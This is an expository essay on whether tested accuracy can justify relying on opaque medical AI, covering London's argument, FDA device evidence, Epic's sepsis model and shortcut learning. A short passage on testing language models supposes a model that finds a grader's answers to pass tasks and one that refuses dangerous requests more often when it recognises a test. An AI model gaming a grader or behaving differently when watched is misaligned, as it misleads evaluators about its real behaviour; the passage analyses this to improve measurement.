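Alex London, the philosopher who denied that the pneumonia model had made a mistake about asthma, set out the argument more carefully in 2019. It comes down to four premises:

1. What entitles a doctor to rely on a decision aid is its reliability.
2. Testing can establish that reliability even if nobody knows how the aid works.
3. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain, and plausible theories have led doctors to harm patients.
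4. Demanding an explanation can cost accuracy, and in medicine lost accuracy can cost lives.

London concludes that a blanket requirement for medical models to be explainable is unfounded and could do harm.

London argues against Swartout's standard, which requires a program to justify its advice from the principles of its field. He thinks this is reasonable in structural engineering, because engineers know enough about materials and loads to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and were still uncertain why it works.

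Some well-explained treatments turned out badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

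London also notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. This is weaker evidence against theory than the mastectomy case, because drugs chosen without any theory might have failed even more often.

London uses the history mainly to answer the objection that relying on opaque models would lower medicine's standards. He thinks careful testing was already the best standard medicine had. He adds that when doctors treat a patient who differs from the people in the trials, they rely on mental associations that are as hard to inspect as the models.

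His conclusion is narrower than the slogan that accuracy is enough, and he attaches demanding conditions to it:

- Regulators should limit each model to named tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses.
- Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of places where people will use it, and look for the circumstances in which it breaks down.
- Before hospitals adopt it, a prospective trial should compare it with current care on outcomes that matter to patients.
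- Hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards, because medical practice changes.

In a prospective study, researchers make a plan and then follow patients forward, while a retrospective study uses existing records. The toy lender's test on 1,000 past loans was retrospective, used one lender's files, and measured only whether the outputs matched the labels. At most, it would meet the requirement for a named task.

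### Computational reliabilism

The general theory behind London's first two premises is computational reliabilism. The philosopher Juan Durán developed it with Nico Formanek for computer simulations in 2018 and with Karin Jongsma for medical AI in 2021. It applies process reliabilism, an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how the retina works. In Durán and Jongsma's version, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes, researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results because the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time.

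A process has to be reliable at the particular task people use it for, not just right most of the time. If 10% of borrowers default, a lender that approves everybody is right 90% of the time but never spots a default.

The definition also leaves open whether anybody has to know that the process is reliable. If a hospital bought an untested model that happened to be reliable, it would only have been lucky. Durán and Formanek therefore list four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks on the program, agreement between different models, a track record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of these requires anyone to follow the computation step by step, though expert knowledge may well include some theory.

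*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies the idea to an unusually hard case. Radio telescopes capture so little of the signal from a black hole that many very different images would fit the data, so imaging algorithms have to add assumptions, for example about how smooth the image is. Nobody can check the result against the black hole itself. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, which is slow. The famous image published in 2019 came from observations made in 2017. The paper concludes that astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results, and that there is little need for an explainable method where such checks exist.

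Some medical predictions are easier to check independently than others. A hospital can confirm a cancer diagnosis with a biopsy. But if a model predicts that a patient will die without intensive care, and the hospital provides it, nobody finds out whether the model was right. Even good checks cover only the conditions under which they were made, and those conditions can change.

### What doctors owe patients

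One objection to the premise that reliability is what matters comes from medical ethics. The American Medical Association's code gives patients a right to ask about their condition and treatment and to have their doctor answer. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's diagnosis can't say what led to it. Some patients may then refuse to believe bad news and put off treatment, and others may stop taking a drug with unpleasant side effects because nobody can tell them why they need it. A model may also rank treatments by priorities that the patient doesn't share, such as prolonging life even if it means more suffering.

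The objection still allows some uses of opaque models. Doctors could use a model like a spellchecker, to point out things they missed, and then confirm them for themselves. Desperately ill patients could also consent to its use, as some do to experimental treatments, because they have little to lose.

However, much of what patients want to know doesn't depend on how the model works. A doctor can explain what the disease is, what the biopsy showed, and how often the model has been right about similar patients. To help a patient put up with side effects, the doctor needs to understand the drug more than the model.

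The point about priorities is harder to answer, because however accurately a model predicts survival, its accuracy can't settle whether survival is worth the suffering. Developers could avoid the problem, even with an opaque model, by having it predict the results of each treatment separately and letting the patient rank the treatments.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that even a good record together with a clear post hoc explanation isn't enough for trust, because trusting an output means deciding to accept it and act on it, which also depends on a person's goals, resources and aversion to risk. London can accept this, since his premise is about what entitles people to rely on a model, without requiring them to do so. For example, a patient could believe that Hinton's AI surgeon cures more people than a human surgeon does and still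 choose the human.

Many patients might not value interpretability over accuracy. According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, participants in a study of citizens' juries were less likely to do so in healthcare than in other settings.

### Whether a tested model is like lithium

A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't fully know how it works, but does know why this patient is getting it. The patient has unstable moods and resembles the people lithium helped in trials. If an opaque model recommends the drug, the doctor may also not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

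London's defenders could reply that the right comparison is with a trial of the model itself. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 patients, half to doctors who follow the model's recommendations and half to doctors who choose as usual, and more patients recover when doctors follow the model. Doctors would then know who took part in the trial and how many got better, which is roughly what they know about lithium. This makes the analogy hold, but only for models that have had such a trial.

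Unlike a drug trial, which measures the effect of a treatment, an ordinary accuracy test measures how well a model's outputs match outcomes the model did not influence. The pneumonia model predicted deaths well, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might still have sent asthmatic patients home.

Models also change in ways that drugs don't. A lithium tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local scanners and record-keeping. Developers also often update a model after release, so a trial of one version is only indirect evidence about the next. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance that lets manufacturers specify updates in advance and then make them without a new submission (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*).

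Even a perfect analogy would show only that doctors needn't avoid opaque models altogether. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that interpretable models could still have advantages that justify preferring them. If two drugs worked equally well and doctors understood only one, they would have some reason to choose the one they understood.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

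Suppose 100 of the people who have a screening scan have cancer. A network that detects 90% of cancers finds three more than a readable model that detects 87%. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that patients gain enough in other ways.

The US defence research agency DARPA assumed this trade-off when it announced its explainable AI project in 2016, describing an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth. She argues that when data are structured and have meaningful features, as medical data often do, simple models can perform about as well as deep networks once somebody has prepared the data properly. She adds that developers who can interpret their results will process the data better the next time, so interpretability can raise accuracy. The newsgroup classifier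 is a small example, since its developers could remove the word "Posting" only after they noticed it.

Her best-known case is the list of three rules that predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS. If age, sex and prior offences are enough to match it, the remaining factors probably add very little, at least in the way COMPAS uses them. But the case doesn't show much about other problems, because a complicated model has an advantage only where there are complicated patterns to find.

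The pneumonia studies differ on whether choosing a readable model sacrifices accuracy. In the 1990s, the researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy when they chose logistic regression over neural networks. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues' readable GA2M slightly outscored a random forest. Any loss in accuracy therefore depends partly on which readable models people have invented.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels is unlikely to identify a tumour. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite studies in which researchers added interpretability constraints to image networks without significantly reducing accuracy, although such networks usually still contain layers that people cannot interpret. Nobody has built a model that writes fluent text and is also simple enough for a person to understand.

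Rudin and Radin suggest that an interpretable model may always be possible and that people just haven't been trying to build one. This claim seems hard to disprove, because any failure to find such a model could mean that nobody had tried hard enough.

In practice, London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Rudin would accept an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if its developers had shown that no interpretable model could be as accurate, and London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model that is no better than an interpretable one. The main difference is that London asks developers to test an opaque model against the available alternatives before using it, while Rudin also expects them to try to build an interpretable one.

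### What clinicians will use

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends readable models even where they are less accurate. Patients benefit from a model only if clinicians use it, and clinicians may refuse to use one they don't understand. Psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This "algorithm aversion" is most common among experts in the subject, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

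Clinicians may also want something other than maximum accuracy. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists thought a model only had to draw their attention to suspicious areas of an image, because they would examine those areas themselves. One said such a model didn't have to be very accurate.

Suppose that clinicians working alone are right 80% of the time, an opaque model is right 95% of the time, and a readable model is right 92% of the time. Clinicians given the opaque model follow it in 60% of cases, while those given the readable model follow it in 90%, and both use their own judgment in the rest. If the cases where they follow the model are otherwise like the cases where they don't, they will be right 89% of the time with the opaque model and 90.8% with the readable one.

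Those figures are invented, and the argument depends on whether real ones look similar. The experiments on reliance give it limited support. Seeing the weights of the apartment-pricing model didn't make people follow it more closely, and the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. If clinicians' preference for readable models is only a prejudice, a hospital might reduce it with training, which would be a smaller sacrifice than permanently accepting lower accuracy.

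*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* also accuses London of assuming that better accuracy leads to better health. That is unfair, because he asks for prospective trials on outcomes that matter to patients, but the criticism applies to anyone who would adopt a model based on its test score alone.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

If tested accuracy had replaced explanation as the basis for trust in medical models, the models that regulators authorise should be well tested. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). None of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves some newly authorised devices for a later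 update if the agency hasn't yet published summaries of its decisions.

Nearly all of these devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 devices cleared by 2023 had taken this route. The pathway involves some testing, but showing that a device resembles an earlier one doesn't explain how it works or prove that patients do better.

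Li and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract from the FDA's public summaries how manufacturers had tested 1,227 devices. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered clinical trials linked from the summaries.

| Study | Evidence counted | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Prospective validation | About 10%, with little change over time |
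| Li and colleagues | Validation at more than one site | Rose from 20% to over 50% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | Prospective data collection | 49 of 691 (7%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | Randomised trial | 6 of 691 (0.9%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Linked registered trial | 34 of 1,357 (2.5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Linked trial of patient outcomes | 3 of 1,357 (0.2%) |

The percentages measure different things. The 7% rises to 16% among the 305 devices whose summaries said how the manufacturer had collected the data. The 2.5% leaves out any trial that the FDA's summary didn't link to, so it is probably too low. It also includes four retrospective studies.

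In a sample of 78 devices that people also checked, GPT-4.1 was right about 90% of the time on both questions. Errors at that rate could shift the 10% figure noticeably but are unlikely to account for the rise in multi-site testing. But some of the rise may come from manufacturers describing their tests more fully, since Li and colleagues could count only what the summaries mention.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* similarly found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for half the devices by the time of approval, and had explicitly stated for a quarter that they hadn't done any. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2% involved randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, so for most devices outsiders couldn't carry out even the simple check that Crawford's question calls for.

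Some of this may be reasonable. A program that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that counts deaths, and the FDA may hold evidence that it leaves out of its public summaries. Li and colleagues suggest that prospective studies are rare because the agency mainly requires them for certain device classes and routes to market.

Still, few of these devices meet London's conditions. Testing at several sites has become much more common, but prospective testing hasn't, and trials of patient outcomes are very rare. Even among the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Hospitals could therefore hardly ever make Hinton's comparison of cure rates.

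The FDA may soon rely on testing more explicitly. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on generative AI that describes a possible "competency assessment", loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. Before a device reached patients, developers would test it on benchmarks and then seek clinical confirmation that it performs as intended. Medical schools also expect students to give reasons for a diagnosis, but the announcement doesn't include that in the assessment. The agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

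## When a test score overstates reliability

The toy lender was right about 87% of 1,000 past loans. Whether anyone should rely on it depends on how often it will be right about new loans, which a test score can predict poorly. London's conditions for using an opaque model, such as testing it in several places and auditing it afterwards, are mostly precautions against this problem.

### What a held-out score proves

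Let $\hat{R}$ be a model's error rate on $n$ test cases, and let $R$ be the error rate it would have on an endless supply of cases from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are far apart:

$$P\big(|\hat{R} - R| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.043$$

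The lender's measured error rate was 13%, so its true error rate should lie between 8.7% and 17.3%. Halving this 4.3-point margin takes four times as many cases. The margin is much wider for rare outcomes. Only 100 of the test loans ended in default, so the measured sensitivity of 60% could be off by 13.6 points either way.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out, opacity makes no difference to reliability established this way, which is a large part of the appeal of the argument from accuracy.

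*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together are enough for a score to carry over to new cases. The test cases must be independent of the model, be drawn independently from a single distribution, and be numerous enough. The formula accounts for the number of cases. The other two conditions depend on how people built the model and collected the data, and nobody can directly test whether the cases were drawn independently from a single distribution.

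The first condition fails if developers use the test set to choose a model. Suppose the lender tries all 256 possible rules on the same 1,000 loans and keeps the best. Part of that rule's score is probably luck. For the margin to hold for all 256 rules at once, $\ln(2/0.05)$ must be replaced with $\ln(2 \times 256/0.05)$, which widens the margin from 4.3 points to 6.8.

Researchers have reused some test sets for years, including ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the basis of the main contest in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt it by following the original method, and found that existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the gap to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were assembled, not to reuse. The gap was smaller for newer models, and years of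 reuse should not have shrunk it. The models' ranking stayed the same, so a developer could still use the original scores to choose between two models, but a hospital that wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs an accurate score.

### A different mix of cases

A distribution shift can cause harm without lowering accuracy. Suppose the lender expands to a region where 2% of borrowers default instead of 10%, and it still refuses 60% of those who would default and approves 90% of good borrowers. Its accuracy rises from 87% to 89.4%. But it now refuses 110 of every 1,000 applicants, and only 12 of those would have defaulted. The share of refused applicants who would have defaulted falls from 40% to 11%.

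More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. Epic's patient records include a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by scoring each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

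Much of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy the University of Michigan researchers found seems to come from the two teams measuring different things, rather than from the model failing in a new place. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a different definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh adds that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong.

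A later study of the same model in nine hospitals is better evidence of a shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It beat the first version at every site, but the sites still differed a good deal:

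| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's results.

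These figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable that early without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

Using a model can change the data used to test it. The study's definition of sepsis relied partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the new version.

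### Shortcuts

The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" had learned a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the data but has no real connection to it. X-rays contain many possible shortcuts, including printed labels and the patient's position. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) mention a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures.

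Test scores overstated the reliability of a series of models for detecting COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers trained networks on one collection of chest X-rays, then tested them on unused images from that collection and on images from other hospitals. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on the images from other hospitals. Networks trained on a collection from a single region had the same problem, although the researchers had expected such a collection to contain fewer shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on images from sources used in training and poor accuracy on images from other sources.

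The good scores on held-out images were genuine. The guarantee covers images from the same source, and in those images the shortcut works.

A network that has learned real signs of disease might still do worse at another hospital because the X-ray machines there are different, so a drop in accuracy isn't proof of a shortcut. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that networks generalized between X-ray machines with the same type of response function (roughly, how a machine turns exposure into brightness) but not between machines with different types.

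### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes two different models get the same score on the test data. If every applicant in the lender's test data has a steady income, for example, the rule "B or C" scores the same as the lender's own rule. Researchers call this underspecification, and it does no harm until the applicants change. Suppose 300 of the next 1,000 applicants have no steady income and their other answers are evenly mixed. The lender's rule refuses all 300, but "B or C" approves 225 of them.

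Testing on a million more applicants with steady incomes would still give the two rules the same score. To tell the rules apart, the lender would first have to notice that applicants without steady incomes were missing from the test data, and then find some.

Neural networks probably produce such ties often. The electrocardiogram networks that differed only in their random starting numbers all predicted well, but their attribution maps matched only loosely. Such networks could easily disagree about an unusual patient, and their test scores don't show which one to prefer.

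### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test cases or their outcomes gets into training or scoring when it shouldn't. The simplest cause is careless splitting of the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from three institutions, one of which supplied 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. If a developer split such a collection at random by image, many patients would appear in both the training and test sets, and a network could then score well by recognising individual patients, for example by their ribs. Splitting by patient prevents this because all of a patient's images stay in the same set.

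A subtler problem with Epic's first sepsis model was that it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's measured accuracy could reflect the doctors' own suspicions. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan data, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated in time.

The scoring itself can also use information from the future. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The usual method picks one score per stay. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Ward staff couldn't pick scores this way because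 they would need to know in advance who will develop sepsis and when. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues then tested, for each hour of the stays, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

That drop may be unusually large. When Wong, Currey and colleagues scored individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon, their AUCs were still between 0.75 and 0.85. The hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study had not tuned the model to their own patients. Scoring each hour separately probably also removed the credit a model gets because most sepsis starts soon after arrival.

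### Testing language models

These conditions are harder to meet for large language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, where test questions and their answers circulate. If a test question was in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, and adding more questions from the same source won't reveal this.

For models that carry out tasks on a computer, testers also have to decide what counts as success. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 programming tasks, but in 15 of them it found the answers the grading program was using. Its score is 60% if the testers accept those 15, 45% if they count them as failures, and 53% if they leave them out. The right choice depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether the model can program should not count the 15, but they are important evidence for someone who wants to know whether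 it will follow instructions.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of test prompts but mistakes no real prompts for tests. On average it will refuse about 97% of the test prompts. With 10,000 prompts, Hoeffding's margin is only 1.4 points, so the testers would be confident that the true rate is above 95%, but in use it would be 90%. The calculation is correct, but the test prompts and the real ones come from different distributions because they differ in the features the model uses to recognise a test.

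### From a score to a claim

People usually want to conclude more from a score than that the model will do equally well on more cases of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka break such conclusions into steps and ask what each one needs:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on more cases from this source | Independent test cases from one distribution, and enough of them |
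| It will do as well on other data | Similar results on related data and problems, and with other measures |
| It is good at the task itself | A test problem, data and a measure that represent the task |
| Nobody could do much better | Varied models, enough data and all the relevant features |
| People should act on its outputs | A decision rule that reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects |

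The third claim is easy to overlook because a test score already seems to measure performance on the task. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits and compared its scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under the three definitions. The model and the patients were the same each time, so how well the model predicts sepsis depends on which definition is chosen.

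ImageNet has a similar weakness. About 20% of its pictures have more than one plausible label, but each has only one official label. To compensate, the contest accepted an answer if the official label was among a model's five guesses. A model could therefore get full marks for a picture of a dog by naming the right breed along with four clearly wrong labels, such as tiger and pirate.

In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to a contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. These low scores don't prove that lives are unpredictable, because the survey may have been too small or may have missed what mattered.

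### Whether explanations find the fault

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital adds to its images. To test whether explanations would alert her, they trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures in one class. They then added the same signal to pictures from other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if it switched its prediction to the altered class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

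They tested four attribution methods with a measure of visual similarity that gives identical pictures a score of 1 and unrelated ones a score close to 0. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps from the faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could find support for her suspicion. But maps from normal networks, which weren't using the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so she could easily conclude that a sound network was using it. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably.

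If the engineer suspects nothing, she may look only at images without the tag. On those images, the maps from faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning, but their own rule of thumb counts a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so with three of the methods the faulty networks' maps did look different. The engineer, however, has no normal network to compare hers with.

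They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some people received a warning about possible shortcuts and others didn't. These are the median answers for classifiers that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
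| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Only people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the faulty classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when people don't know what to look for.

That may be slightly too harsh. Among people who had not been warned, every kind of explanation lowered the median answer for faulty classifiers from 4 to 3. Maps and concept scores left the median for normal classifiers at 4, so they seem to have helped people tell the two apart somewhat. But an answer of 3 is closer to indecision than to rejection, and a hospital might well have gone ahead with a faulty classifier.

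*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. It also proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The two papers may be more compatible than they seem, because explanations of good and bad networks can differ measurably without anyone noticing.

Other researchers change the image and watch the output, which is closer to an experiment. *Mask of Truth* covers parts of medical images. If a network still predicts well with the relevant part covered, it must be using something else. This gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. In photographs of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma, the test scores showed no sign of a shortcut but didn't rule one out. An attribution map might not have helped either, since a network can use the wrong feature within the right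 region. *RoentMod* edits X-rays instead of covering parts of them, so that researchers can see whether a network's output changes as it should.

### Data checks and outside tests

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* reports the view that explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that preparing the data better or detecting unfamiliar inputs is more efficient. The evidence mostly supports this view, since outside tests exposed the problems with the sepsis model and the COVID-19 networks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* proposes software that screens a collection of X-rays before anyone trains a model on it and flags images for people to check.

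Detecting a shift can also be much faster than waiting for errors. The toy lender may need years to learn who defaults, but it can count how many applicants lack a steady income on the day they apply. If the test data included nobody like them, the lender knows immediately that its test score doesn't measure the model's accuracy for them.

Testing a model at other hospitals can reveal a drop in accuracy but not its cause, and it will miss a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. A program that looks for unfamiliar inputs won't flag a hospital tag that appeared throughout training. Explanations can suggest what to investigate in these cases. A language model's written reasoning might include a remark that a prompt looks like a test. The absence of such a remark would prove little, because written reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer.

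Epic's first sepsis model is probably the best argument for reading a model when possible. It was a form of logistic regression, so people could have read its weights if Epic had published them. A doctor could then have seen antibiotics among the predictors and asked about them when Epic released the model in 2018, before the Michigan results in 2021.

The second version combines many decision trees and is harder to read, but Dutta and colleagues list medication among its inputs, which raises the same question. To test this, they kept only the scores from before doctors had ordered intravenous antibiotics or blood cultures, and the AUC under the definition used in training didn't fall. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

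## From average accuracy to a single person and a decision

Suppose a lender has avoided shortcuts and leakage, and its test score is a fair guide to how often its model will be right about new applicants. The score still doesn't show whether the model is right about K, whether it predicts what matters, or whether anyone will be better off if people act on its predictions.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

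Two models that predict who will default can each be 90% accurate on the same 1,000 borrowers and still disagree about as many as 200 of them. If they are wrong about the same 100 people, they agree about everybody. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about 200 people, and exactly one model is right about each. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about roughly 10 people and they will disagree about roughly 180.

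Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models disagree about particular individuals. Breiman was among the first to describe it, calling it the "Rashomon effect". It can arise even when developers are careful, because they have to choose the data, features and settings, and other reasonable choices would have produced a different model.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose two ways to measure the disagreement. Both start from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of models whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. For a person $x$, let $n_1$ be the number of models in the set that predict default and $n_0$ the number that predict repayment. The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

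$$c_{\mathcal{R}}(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1, n_0\}}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 3 out of 10 equally good models would approve K, K's conflict ratio is 0.3. The second measure, $\delta$-ambiguity, is the share of people in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ whose conflict ratio is above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{A}_\delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[c_{\mathcal{R}}(x) > \delta\big]$$

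With $\delta = 0$, ambiguity counts everyone about whom even one model dissents, so a high value can sound worse than it is. Suppose ten models are each wrong about a different 100 of the 1,000 borrowers. For each borrower, one model dissents and the other nine are right. The ambiguity is therefore 100%, even though a majority vote would make no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.4, the ambiguity would be zero.

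For most kinds of model, nobody can list the whole set, so Frohnapfel and colleagues train many models with different settings and resampled data and keep the accurate ones. On data about criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, 500 small decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48% at $\delta = 0$, and an exhaustive list of more than two million trees gave 52%. The predictions for about half of these people therefore depended on which tree a developer picked, although for some of them only a few trees may have given a different prediction from the rest.

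The tolerance also affects the result. It was 5 percentage points for the defendants, on a score that penalised large trees as well as errors, and 10 points in an experiment on predicting who has a job. The best tree in that experiment was right 77.6% of the time, so the set could include trees that were right only 67.6% of the time. Few people would call two such trees equally good.

Some tolerance is reasonable because the best score is partly luck. In a test on artificial data, half the cases had labels that were effectively coin flips, so no model could have an expected accuracy above 75%. The best trained model scored 78.2%.

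### Accuracy for one person

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act already asks for something like this from high-risk systems, although those duties don't apply yet. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and technical documentation that includes "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". They suggest that suppliers should let users look up the conflict ratio for each individual, and that users should involve a human when it is high. They accept that the Act doesn't require the second step. Whether it requires the first is also open to dispute, because its full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a supplier could argue that separate figures for groups are enough.

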